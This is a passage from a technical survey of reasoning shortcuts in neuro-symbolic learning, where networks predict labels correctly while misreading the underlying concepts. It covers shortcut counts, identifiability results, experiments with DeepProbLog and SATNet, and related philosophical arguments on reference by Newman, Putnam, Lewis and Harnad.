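A network can also spread its probability over several interpretations of the same input. According to a theorem by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog reaches the highest likelihood if and only if, for each training example, it gives probability only to concept vectors that fit the label. How it divides the probability among those vectors doesn't affect the likelihood. If its outputs can depend on one another, it can give a scene with a pedestrian a 50% chance of being "pedestrian only" and a 50% chance of being "red light only", and the rule still yields "stop" with certainty. There are infinitely many such mixtures,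 so the theory's count includes only *deterministic* shortcuts, which always map the same true concepts to the same predicted concepts.

### Counting the shortcuts

Let $\alpha$ be a map from true concept vectors to predicted ones. The number of deterministic shortcuts, from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} \;-\; 1.$$

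The sum covers every map that the network could learn and counts those that preserve all the labels. Subtracting 1 removes the correct grounding.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a simpler form for the case in which the data contain every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map. Let $S_y$ be the set of concept vectors with the label $y$, and $|S_y|$ its size. Each vector in the set can turn into any vector in the same set, so the number of label-preserving maps is

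$$\prod_{y} |S_y|^{|S_y|}.$$

In XOR of two bits, for example, the pairs 00 and 11 share one label, and 01 and 10 share the other. If the extractor sees both bits together, it can read 00 as either 00 or 11 without changing the label, and each of the other pairs also has two options. That makes $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ label-preserving maps, out of 256 possible maps from the four pairs to themselves. One of the 16 is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts. The table shows the correct map and three of the shortcuts, assuming that all four pairs are equally common.

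| Reading of 00, 01, 10, 11 | What the network has learned | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | the intended bits | 100% | 100% |
| 00, 10, 01, 11 | the bits in reverse order | 100% | 50% |
| 00, 01, 01, 00 | only whether the bits differ | 100% | 50% |
| 11, 10, 01, 00 | the opposite of each bit | 100% | 0% |

Averaged over all 16 maps, concept accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

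If one network reads each bit separately, it can only keep both values, swap them, map both to 0, or map both to 1. The last two maps give wrong labels for 01 and 10, so the only shortcut left is the swap described in the previous section.

Reading the digits separately has a much larger effect on addition, so both camps can cite this task. With all hundred pairs of digits in the data, the product formula gives about $5 \times 10^{78}$ label-preserving maps for an extractor that reads both digits together. If the extractor reads them separately, only the correct map remains, as the k-unambiguity theorem guarantees.

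### What the count depends on

The formula depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the loss that determines which maps are optimal, and the family of maps that the network can learn. In the driving example, if the only concepts are "pedestrian" and "red light", one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$ maps preserve the labels and 26 of them are shortcuts.

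If the label were the number $2a+b$ instead of "$a$ or $b$", each combination of the two bits would have its own label and there would be no shortcuts. Few engineers can change what a car has to do, but they can sometimes add a fact about the world. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the concept "green light" and a rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights then breaks the rule whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, provided such scenes are in the data. But a network that reports a pedestrian for every red light, and never reports a red light, still obeys both rules. Addition has no such fix, because the rules of arithmetic can't be changed.

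If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can classify that combination in any of four ways, including as an empty road. This raises the number of maps from 27 to 36.

An added loss can reward concepts from which a second network can redraw the input. This excludes maps that merge different combinations, leaving $3! = 6$ of the 27, including the swap. Redrawing is practical for digits, but for a street the system would first have to isolate the pedestrian from the background. A loss on labelled concepts is stronger, but a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the others. Labelling every image that shows only a pedestrian leaves 9 maps, and also labelling those that show only a red light leaves 3. Marconato and colleagues point out that the labelling needed to remove every shortcut therefore grows with the number of combinations,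 which doubles with each yes-or-no concept.

**Network family.** Reading the parts of an input separately shrinks the family of maps, as in XOR and addition.

### Knowledge complexity and unbounded risk

A different measure looks only at how much the labels reveal. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, define the *complexity* of a knowledge base as the number of concept vectors that conflict with a label, averaged over the labels in the data:

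$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c,y) \not\models K\}\Big].$$

"Complexity" is a slightly misleading name, because a high value means that the rules are informative. If there are $C$ concept vectors, the maximum is $C-1$, reached when every label excludes all vectors except the true one. The value depends on the data as well as the rules. A sum of 0 excludes 99 of the 100 possible digit pairs, while a sum of 1 excludes 98, because it could be 0+1 or 1+0.

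The table compares four rules for two bits, with all four combinations equally common.

| Label | Knowledge complexity (maximum 3) | Shortcuts if the network reads both bits together | Shortcuts if it reads each bit separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a+b$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $a+b$ | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| $a$ XOR $b$ | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| $a$ or $b$ | 1.5 | 26 | 0 |

Knowledge complexity ranks the rules correctly for a network that reads both bits together. It gets XOR and "or" the wrong way round for separate reading, since it takes no account of the network. (The zero for "or" doesn't rescue the driving task, because it applies only when one network asks the same question about two separate images.)

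Yang and colleagues use the measure to show how bad a shortcut can get. Their *shortcut risk* is the loss on the true concepts minus the loss on the labels:

$$R_s = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(g \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x; K)\big].$$

They proved that if $D < C-1$ and the network can express any map from inputs to concepts, some network has a label loss of zero and an unlimited concept loss. For example, a network could give the true concepts of a pedestrian scene probability $\varepsilon$ and put the rest on "red light only". Both lead to the same label, so the label loss on that scene is zero. The concept loss is $-\ln \varepsilon$, which is 4.6 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%, 13.8 when it is one in a million, and grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

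An unbounded shortcut risk is less serious than it sounds, because it reflects how confident the network's errors are and gives little indication of how common they are. A network that misread only one scene in a thousand would have a concept accuracy of 99.9%, but its shortcut risk could still be infinite. The number of shortcuts and the concept accuracy are better measures of how much of the meaning the network gets wrong.

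Yang and colleagues also obtained finite limits by restricting the network. One restriction forbids overconfidence by requiring that the most probable concept vector be at most $\eta$ times as probable as the least probable one. The expected risk is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(C-D) + \ln \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln C,$$

which falls as the rules become more informative. But a low risk of this kind doesn't mean that the concepts are right. For XOR with $\eta = 9$ the limit is about 3.2, while a network that gives all four pairs equal probability, and so has learned nothing, has a risk of only 0.7. The other restriction is that no wrong concept vector ever gets more than a small probability. Yang and colleagues have in mind a network pretrained on annotated concepts, so here the meaning comes partly from the annotations.

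Yang and colleagues found in experiments that shortcut risk fell as knowledge complexity rose, both for abductive learning and for the other neuro-symbolic methods.

### When a count of zero is enough

The shortcut count leaves a gap, because it covers only deterministic maps. A task might have no deterministic shortcuts and still let a network get perfect labels by hedging between several readings. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, closed this gap with a condition called *extremality*. It concerns the inference layer, the part of the system that turns concept probabilities into label probabilities. Take two concept vectors $c$ and $c'$ that lead to different labels, and a network that gives them the probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, both above zero. Extremality requires that

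$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda c + (1-\lambda) c'\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\ \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big).$$

The system must give its most likely label a lower probability when it divides probability between two readings than when it assigns all of it to the better one. DeepProbLog meets this condition. If it divides probability equally between 0+1 and 0+2, it gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each, whereas either reading alone would give its sum a probability of 100%.

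Fuzzy logic doesn't always behave this way. One common version of "or" adds the two degrees of truth and caps the total at 1. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to an empty road and 0.5 to a road with both a pedestrian and a red light. "Pedestrian" and "red light" then each have a degree of truth of 0.5, so "pedestrian or red light" is fully true. The network gets a perfect score for "stop" even though it gives the empty road half its probability. The product version from the first section gives 0.75, so the network's uncertainty lowers its score.

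With extremality, having no deterministic shortcuts is enough to ensure that a network that reaches the maximum likelihood has grounded every concept correctly. Averaged over the images with the same true concepts, any extractor behaves like a weighted mixture of deterministic maps. If some map in the mixture gave a wrong label, the system would give the right label a probability below one and miss the maximum likelihood. Every map in the mixture must therefore preserve the labels, and if the correct map is the only one that does, it has all the weight.

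The theorem gives a guarantee similar to He and Li's, but without assuming that the network has already sorted the images into clusters. Both sides accept that uniqueness is what matters, so the remaining disagreement with the optimists is over how often a realistic task has it.

### When the network learns the rules too

So far the rules have been fixed and correct, but many systems have to learn them. *Concept-based models* predict concepts from the input, then apply a simple learned layer, often a linear one, to get the label. People use them because their decisions are easier to explain. Bortolotti and colleagues studied what happens to shortcuts in this setting.

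Their main example is the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. This task is already very ambiguous when the rule is fixed. Even if a single network processes each digit separately and sees every pair, it can interpret each digit as any digit of the same parity, or each as any digit of the opposite parity. That leaves $2 \times 5^{10}$, or about 19.5 million, interpretations that fit the rule.

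If the model also learns the rule, it can predict the training labels without recognizing individual digits. Suppose the training data contain pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs in which an odd digit comes before an even one. The model can learn a single bit for each image, 1 for odd and 0 for even, and subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which are the correct labels. When an even digit comes before an odd one, the result is −1, which isn't a label. Bortolotti and colleagues call such a combination of concepts and rules a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

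This required relaxing the definition of correct meaning. A learned concept has no name until somebody inspects it, so a model can reorder its concepts or rename their values without penalty, as long as the learned rule undoes the change. By this standard, the abductive learning system would make no mistake if it swapped 0 and 1 and rewrote its operation to match.

Even with the lower standard, the ambiguity grows. In the XOR example, if the extractor sees both bits and the rule can be any function of two bits, 168 combinations of extractor and rule give the right labels. Only 8 of them have the intended meaning up to reordering and renaming, which leaves 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 under the fixed rule. In one of the 160, the extractor computes XOR itself and stores the answer in the first bit, and the rule simply copies that bit, so a person could easily understand the rule without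 learning anything about XOR.

The positive result extends to learned rules. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, a model must learn the intended concepts and rule if no deterministic joint shortcuts exist. But in their experiments, remedies that work for fixed rules often failed. The learned layer tended to compute a function much simpler than the true one. Labelling the concepts improved concept accuracy but did not always recover the rule. In the odd-sum task, for example, a model could read every digit correctly and still learn that the sum is odd only when the first digit is odd and the second is even, a rule that fits all the training pairs.

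### What trained networks learned

Shortcuts that exist on paper might never appear in practice, so several papers in 2023 trained networks and looked at their concepts.

In the simplest experiment, Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog's likelihood to train a small network on the XOR of three bits. The network received the bits themselves rather than images. In this task, $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ maps preserve the labels, and the network learned a shortcut. Adding a loss for reconstructing the input reduced the number of maps to $4! \times 4! = 576$, but the network still learned a shortcut.

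*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* measured how often this happens on XOR and on digit addition, by checking the concepts of models that predicted the labels almost perfectly. When the network read the items separately, none of these models had a shortcut. The theory predicts this for three-bit XOR, because inverting all three bits changes the answer, which rules out the one shortcut that remained with two bits.

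Reading each digit separately does not help if the data are too narrow. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on four kinds of sum with even digits: 0+6, 4+6, 2+8 and 4+8. The reading of 6 determines all the others, and it can be any digit from 1 to 6. If the network reads 6 as 1, it must read 0 as 5, 4 as 9, 8 as 3 and 2 as 7, and all four sums still come out right. Every digit is wrong in five of the six possible readings, and DeepProbLog did learn a shortcut.

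The later paper used a larger version, with sums of two even digits and sums of two odd digits. It reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The models scored between 85% and 99% on the labels and below 1% on the concepts. Random guessing would get about 10% of the digits right, so a score below 1% means the networks had learned to tell the digits apart but consistently gave them the wrong names.

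On real dashcam images, the scores were 71.4% for the labels and 39.4% for the concepts. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the label score was far from perfect and some of the concept errors may be due to difficult images. The gap does show that a label score is a poor guide to the concepts behind it.

The digit tasks were small and the systems are now several years old, but newer work has mostly extended the finding. In their August 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies tried on the dashcam task, including labelled concepts, and none removed all the shortcuts.

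### Networks that cannot learn every map

One objection is that the theorems assume the network can learn any function, which no real network can do. Many of the shortcuts in the count are bizarre. For example, some of the $5 \times 10^{78}$ maps for addition turn 3+4 into 7+0 and 4+3 into 2+5. An ordinary image classifier, trained by small adjustments to its weights, might never learn such a map.

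The objection is partly right, and the theory can accommodate it because it counts only maps that the network can learn. Reading the digits separately reduces the count from $5 \times 10^{78}$ to one, which gives the optimists considerable support. Marconato and colleagues also acknowledge that networks can learn the intended concepts even when the rules permit others. The theorems establish which groundings get the best score, but not which of them training will find.

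But separate reading of a street scene requires boxes around the pedestrians and traffic lights. Hand-drawn boxes are seldom available, and automatic detectors make mistakes. A pedestrian detector has also usually been trained on labelled pedestrians, in which case the rules no longer give the concept its meaning. Marconato and colleagues say that extending the guarantees for separate reading to broader families of networks is still an open problem.

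The objection also fails for shortcuts that come from symmetries of the rules. Suppose a network detects pedestrians and red lights perfectly, and we exchange the weights that lead to those two outputs. The new network has the same size and architecture and computes the same features from the image. The only difference is that each output now has the other's name. Any limit on complexity that permits the correct network also permits this one, and under the driving rule the two networks get the same score on every image.

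## The philosophical argument that a theory cannot fix its own interpretation

Philosophers raised a more general form of this doubt long before anyone trained such networks. They asked whether a theory, meaning a set of sentences that somebody accepts as true, can determine what its own words refer to. The best-known argument concludes that it can't, however many sentences the theory contains. If so, it is puzzling that the rules of addition fixed the meaning of all ten digits.

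### Newman's objection to pure structure

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman illustrated this with a group of people and a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances. The people and the dots have the same structure, although knowing someone is a very different relation from being joined by a line on paper.

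Newman objected that if we know only structure, we know almost nothing. In effect, Russell claimed that some relation with a certain structure exists among the things in the world. But if there are the right number of things, we can always make up such a relation by listing pairs. Suppose the structure has four members, one of them related to each of the other three, with no other links. We can take any four objects, choose one, and pair it with each of the others. These three pairs form a relation with the required structure, so the claim is true of any four objects.

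Russell could have replied that a list of pairs isn't a real relation. Newman therefore named his four objects a, α, β and γ, and pointed out that "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly the right pairs. This relation is more than a list, but it is trivial. To exclude it, Russell would have to say that the structure of the world comes from an *important* relation, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as two events being close together in space and time.

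The driving rule becomes just as empty if we leave its concepts open, though this analogy isn't Newman's. The rule is then just the claim that scenes have two properties such that a driver stops exactly when at least one is present. This is true of every driver, because both properties could be "the driver stopped here".

### Putnam's permutations

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) extended the problem to entire languages. He argued that theoretical constraints (the sentences that must come out true) and operational constraints (the results of observation) together still leave open what words refer to. The simplest version of the argument, which he developed in his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), works by shuffling the objects that the words stand for.

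A toy world contains only a cat, a dog and a mat. The dog is chasing the cat, and the cat is on the mat. An interpretation assigns each name an object, and every other word the objects or pairs of objects that it is true of. The table shows the usual interpretation and a shuffled one, which replaces the cat with the dog, the dog with the mat, and the mat with the cat.

| Word | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
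|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the mat |
| "cat" | the cat | the dog |
| "dog" | the dog | the mat |
| "mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "chases" | the dog and the cat, in that order | the mat and the dog, in that order |
| "is on" | the cat and the mat, in that order | the dog and the cat, in that order |

"Rex chases Tom" is true under both interpretations. In the second, "Rex" refers to the mat, "Tom" refers to the dog, and "chases" relates the mat to the dog. "Tom chases Rex" is false under both. "Every cat is on a mat" stays true because the only "cat" is now the dog, the only "mat" is now the cat, and "is on" relates the dog to the cat.

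The same holds for every other sentence in this language. Let $I$ be the usual interpretation, $\pi$ the shuffle, and $I^\pi$ the shuffled interpretation. For any relation word $R$ and any objects $a$ and $b$,

$$(a,b) \in I(R) \iff (\pi(a),\pi(b)) \in I^{\pi}(R),$$

because $\pi$ never sends two objects to the same place. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values. So do sentences that combine them with "and" or "not", because these depend only on the truth of their parts. "Every" and "some" still cover the same three objects. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange three objects, so the usual interpretation has five rivals. With ten objects it would have 3,628,799.

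The shuffle also changes the sense of "chases", so it is no objection that mats don't chase dogs in the usual sense of the word.

Observation can rule out some rivals. If people can see which object is the mat, "mat" must keep its reference, and the only remaining rival swaps the cat and the dog. If they can also see what is on the mat, that rival fails too, because "is on" would have to cover the dog and the mat. Putnam accounted for this by holding the observable facts fixed, which leaves the ambiguity in words for things that nobody observes, such as electrons. But he added that if only our sensations are fixed, even "cat" and "dog" can be reinterpreted.

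### Whether a causal condition is just more theory

One natural response is that causes connect words to things, since people say "cat" because of cats. Putnam replied that adding a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose we add the phrase "prompts people to say 'cat'" to the small language above. The phrase is true of the cat before the shuffle and of the dog after it. The sentence "Cats prompt people to say 'cat'" therefore stays true, so adding the phrase doesn't rule out the shuffled interpretation. The word "causes" can help fix reference only if something has already fixed what "causes" itself refers to.

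Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credited Newman with anticipating the argument but thought Putnam had misunderstood what a causal condition is. An interpretation can make every sentence of the causal theory true without connecting each word to the thing that causes people to use it. The shuffled interpretation makes them all true, but it fails the causal condition because dogs don't prompt people to say "cat". The condition constrains reference by being true, whether or not anybody believes it. Lewis credited the philosopher Michael Devitt with making this reply first.

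Lewis admitted that this wouldn't silence a sceptic, who can ask what the words in each new reply refer to. He wrote that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." He thought the underlying mistake was to assume that people settle what their words refer to entirely by deciding it. If that were true, any condition on reference would be one more thing they had said, and its words would need interpreting too.

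Putnam blamed the problem on the idea that people could know everything about how to use a language and still need to find an interpretation for it. He did not conclude that "cat" might refer to dogs. He wrote, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." On his view, understanding a language means knowing how to verify its sentences, and the shuffled interpretation is wrong because we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs. Lewis could keep the realism that Putnam gave up, because he denied that every condition on reference is just more theory.

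The dispute has a practical analogue in training. Suppose engineers worry that the `pedestrian` output responds to red lights. They could add an output called `caused_by_pedestrian` and a rule that the two outputs must agree. But the network can satisfy this rule by copying whatever `pedestrian` does, so the addition is just more theory. If the engineers instead train the network on images in which a person has marked the pedestrians, a network with swapped concepts will get a worse score. The marks help because they depend on real pedestrians, and they do so without the network containing a theory of how they were made.

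### Natural divisions in the world

Lewis thought that causal theories of reference often work, but he preferred a different condition, which he took from the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Most classes we could define are arbitrary jumbles, and only a few follow real similarities between things. Lewis called these few *eligible* to be what words refer to. The shuffled "chases" is a poor candidate because in a larger world it would cover many pairs of things with nothing in common.

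Eligibility comes in degrees. The basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible, and other classes rank lower the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these properties. Lewis ranked silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above the invented class of "grue" things, which are either green and examined before a certain date or blue and not examined before it. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances making the theory true against giving its words eligible referents. It can still include odd referents. Lewis, for example, referred to an object made up of his coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe.

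Applied to networks by analogy, this idea counts against some reasoning shortcuts, such as a `red_light` output that responds to both red lights and pedestrians, which have little in common apart from making the car stop. It doesn't help with an exact swap, because the swapped network uses the same two classes as the correct one and only exchanges their names. Clustering, which looks for natural divisions in the data, has the same limit.

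### Harnad and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols inside a machine could have meaning for the machine itself, rather than only for the people who read them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more unknown symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might still manage it by drawing on that language and on what they know about the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a first language in this way would be impossible, even with all of Chinese literature to read.

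His solution begins with two abilities. *Discriminating* means telling whether two things are the same or different, and *identifying* means giving a thing its correct name. To discriminate between horses, a system can compare copies of what its senses receive. To identify a horse, it also needs a detector for the features that separate horses from everything else. Once "horse" and "stripes" have such detectors, a rule that combines them, such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes", would let the system recognise a zebra at first sight.

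Harnad proposed that neural networks could learn these detectors from sensory input "paired with feedback indicating their names". Concept extractors usually don't get this feedback. His test was also stricter than label accuracy. The system had to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He argued that this ability would fix the interpretation of the symbols, but wouldn't guarantee any subjective understanding.

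A network that learns a reasoning shortcut can have one of his two abilities without the other. The networks that consistently gave digits the wrong names, for example, could discriminate the digits but couldn't identify them. A network with collapsed concepts has also lost some of its ability to discriminate.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad posed his grounding problem only for symbolic AI. He thought neural networks avoid the problem as long as they aren't meant to be symbol systems. But a concept extractor is built to supply symbols to a set of rules, so it needs the grounding that Harnad described.

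### Applying the argument to a trained network

Putnam briefly imagined the brain as a computer with its own inner language, and argued that a program which refers only to what is inside the computer can't determine what that language is about. A concept extractor is less limited because its images and observed labels come from outside, so Putnam's argument applies to it only partly and by analogy.

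The main difference is that Putnam could reinterpret every word at once. Suppose a network reads every 4 as a 9 and every 9 as a 4. Putnam could make all the sums come out right by also changing what "+" means, to

$$a \oplus b = \pi^{-1}(a) + \pi^{-1}(b),$$

where $\pi$ is the swap. Two images of 4 would become 9 ⊕ 9, which equals 8, as it should. This works for all 3,628,800 ways of rearranging the ten digits. In training, however, "+" is a fixed piece of code, so a rearrangement survives only if

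$$\pi(a) + \pi(b) = a + b$$

for every pair in the data. If the data include all the pairs, only the correct reading survives. The rules of addition can therefore fix the digits because somebody has already fixed "+" and the labels.

Putnam's argument applies fully to the digits in Sudoku, because all nine are interchangeable. Some of the freedom to reinterpret symbols also returns when a system learns its own rules, as happened with the unknown operation in the abductive learning system.

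Lewis's account of how new words enter a language fits the usual case more closely. He imagined a detective who suspects that a couple committed a series of murders and names them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. The detective's other words already have meanings, so a theory about what Jack did and what Jill did can pick out the two people. But if the theory is only that at least one of them was present at every murder, it doesn't determine which of them is Jack. "Pedestrian" and "red light" have the same problem in the driving rule. Lewis accepted this limited ambiguity and denied only that all words could be ambiguous in this way at once.

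Putnam's argument threatens the idea that there is any fact about what "cat" refers to. The case of a trained network is also different, because there is a fact about which images activate its `pedestrian` output, and anyone with suitable test images can check it. This is true even if the rules and labels do not determine which network training produces.

Language models that learn only from text are closer to Harnad's dictionary. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes models that must treat a text the same way however someone relabels its letters, so they can't rely on fixed symbols. With enough text, such a model can work out the relabelling, since most wrong guesses would produce strings that don't occur in the language. This supports the optimists' claim that structure can identify symbols with different roles, but the structure identifies a symbol only by its relations to other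 symbols. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) applies an ambiguity argument to this limitation, and contends that learning to predict words teaches a model neither the concepts behind them nor which word expresses which concept.

Finally, Putnam's interpretations exist whether or not anything could learn them, but a network has to learn its mapping from examples, and some mappings are harder to learn than others. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports a related result for text, from training GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on artificial languages made by systematically altering natural language. The models could learn languages with heavily altered grammar if the information about meaning was still complete, but how well they learned varied greatly with the type of alteration. If concept extractors also learn some mappings more easily than others, that could exclude many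 of the stranger shortcuts, though not an exact swap of two names.

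## The view that clusters and examples must supply what rules lack

In 2019 Po-Wei Wang, Priya Donti, Bryan Wilder and Zico Kolter introduced SATNet, a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. They attached it to an image classifier and trained the two together on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits. The combined system completed 63.2% of new puzzles without an error, and the classifier appeared to have been given no labels for the digits.

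A year later, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the classifier had received labels after all. The training loss compared SATNet's output with the solution in all 81 cells, including those already filled in by the puzzle. SATNet copies those cells from its input to its output, so there the loss compared the classifier's reading of each image with the correct digit. When Chang and colleagues computed the loss on the empty cells alone, SATNet solved 0% of the puzzles, even in training, and the classifier never read digits better than chance. A version that received the puzzles as symbols still solved 97.6%, so the problem was in connecting images to symbols.

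The training puzzles contain enough information to identify the digits, so ambiguity doesn't explain this failure. The rules of Sudoku treat all nine digits alike, but the training answers for the empty cells are ordinary numerals. If the answer in an empty cell is 7, none of the images in the same row shows a 7. With enough puzzles, someone who knows the rules could identify every digit this way. SATNet had to learn the rules and the digits together, and it made no progress. It also had trouble with a much easier test, in which it only had to read one digit and learn a fixed renaming of the ten values. With some settings it did no better than guessing, and it needed careful tuning to reach 99%.

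Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the system by sorting the images first. They used InfoGAN, a network that learns to generate images and, without any labels, picks out features that vary between them, such as slant, thickness and shape. It groups MNIST digits by value with about 95% accuracy. The groups have no names, so the next step was to match each one to a numeral. For cluster $i$ and numeral $j$, Topan and colleagues calculated

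$$P_{ij} = \exp\big[-\mathrm{BCE}(y_j, \hat{y}_i)\big],$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ gives the predicted probability of cluster $i$ in each cell, $y_j$ marks the cells where the solution has numeral $j$, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures how badly the two disagree. The score is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 for a poor one. Training rewarded each cluster for having one numeral that matched it well. SATNet got only 22.3% of the cells right during this step, about twice what guessing would give, but that was enough to reveal which numeral belonged to which cluster.

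With the names fixed, ordinary training raised the share of solved puzzles from 0% to 64.8%. SATNet with the leaked labels reached 66.5% in the same experiments. But the repair was fragile because it needed clusters that were at least about 88% accurate, and four out of ten InfoGAN runs fell below that.

That settled the dispute about SATNet, and later work still sorts images into groups before reasoning about them. Researchers now mostly find the groups' names by an explicit search or from a few labelled images. The wider problem of getting the neural and symbolic parts of a system to share meanings is still open. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists it among the field's current challenges and attributes it to training tasks that allow groundings their designers did not foresee.

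### Naming clusters by trying every assignment

The simplest form of the idea is *training-free naming*, which leaves the network unchanged and chooses only which symbol names each cluster. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the network that turns images into features.
2. Group the features into clusters, one for each symbol.
3. For every possible assignment of symbols to clusters, count how many training examples obey the rules.
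4. Keep the assignment with the highest count.

If $z_i$ lists the clusters of the images in example $i$, and $\sigma$ is an assignment of symbols to clusters, the method chooses

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\max_{\sigma} \sum_i \mathbb{1}\{(\sigma(z_i), y_i) \models K\}.$$

Suppose there are three clusters, A, B and C, and each of the symbols 0, 1 and 2 names one cluster. The first training example is an image from A and an image from B, labeled with the sum 1. The second is two images from B, labeled with the sum 2.

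| A, B, C | A+B (should be 1) | B+B (should be 2) | Examples satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first example leaves two assignments, and the second leaves only the correct one. C gets the name 2 because no other name is left for it, even though neither example includes an image from C.

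The result depends on the clusters. Suppose B contains both 1s and 2s, while the 0s are split between A and C because some people write them narrower. A 0 and a 1 can then appear as A+B=1 or C+B=1, and no assignment satisfies both because A and C need different names. A 0 and a 2 can appear as A+B=2, which contradicts A+B=1. The search still returns the assignment that breaks the fewest examples. If its score is low, that is a useful warning that the clusters are wrong, and it requires no labelled concepts. A perfect score is less informative because several assignments may share it.

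With $k$ clusters and $k$ symbols there are $k!$ assignments, which is 6 for three clusters, 3,628,800 for ten, and about $8 \times 10^{67}$ for the 52 cards in a deck. A program can skip many of them. In the example, A+B=1 rules out 2 as the name for A before the program considers B or C. The matrix that Topan and colleagues used avoids the search, since nine clusters and nine numerals need only 81 scores, compared with 362,880 assignments.

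The naming problem is the puzzle that He and Li analysed. They proved that a task is learnable exactly when the puzzle has a single solution, assuming the clusters are already given. Supporters of clustering think that finding the clusters is most of the difficulty, and that rules are a poor tool for it.

*Embed2Sym* (Aspis, Broda and colleagues, 2022) is a system along these lines, although it does some training first. As *A-NeSI* (2022) describes it, a network learns to turn each digit image into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) and to predict the sum from the embeddings. The system then clusters the embeddings and uses symbolic reasoning to assign clusters to digits. The sum is thus used both to shape the clusters and to determine which digits they represent.

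This can go wrong when the label doesn't require the distinctions that the names do. A network has to tell all ten digits apart to predict the exact sum of any two, but it needs only one bit per digit to predict whether the sum is odd. In the second case, its embeddings may fall into two clusters instead of ten, and no search over names could then recover the digits. *Embed2Rule scalable neuro-symbolic learning via latent space weak-labelling* (Aspis, Albinhassan and colleagues, 2024) continued the approach and presents it as a way to handle more latent concepts than most systems that train all their parts together can.

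### Pretraining an abductive learner without labels

Abductive learning normally starts from a random network, so its first corrections are close to arbitrary. In *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction*, Jia, Han and colleagues (2025) first pretrained the image classifier as an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then redraws the image from them. They used as many numbers as there were symbols, so that each number could stand for one symbol. After pretraining, they still didn't know which number went with which symbol, so they chose the mapping that best matched the knowledge base. For equations made of 0, 1, + and =, there are only 24 mappings to compare. The usual cycle of prediction and correction followed.

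On one set of handwritten equations, the system reached 96.7% accuracy with only five queries to the knowledge base in each round, while six other search methods reached between 61% and 88%. It reached about 72% on two other datasets. These figures measure how well the system judged whole equations, and the comparison was between ways of searching for corrections. They don't show how many symbols the pretrained network had named correctly or how much pretraining helped.

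There are two reasons to doubt that this step alone could settle the names. An autoencoder need not use one number per symbol, since it could redraw the images just as well from numbers that mix shape with slant. If the system also has to learn the operation, as in Dai and colleagues' original experiment, a mapping that swaps 0 and 1 fits the knowledge base as well as the correct one.

### One labelled image per concept

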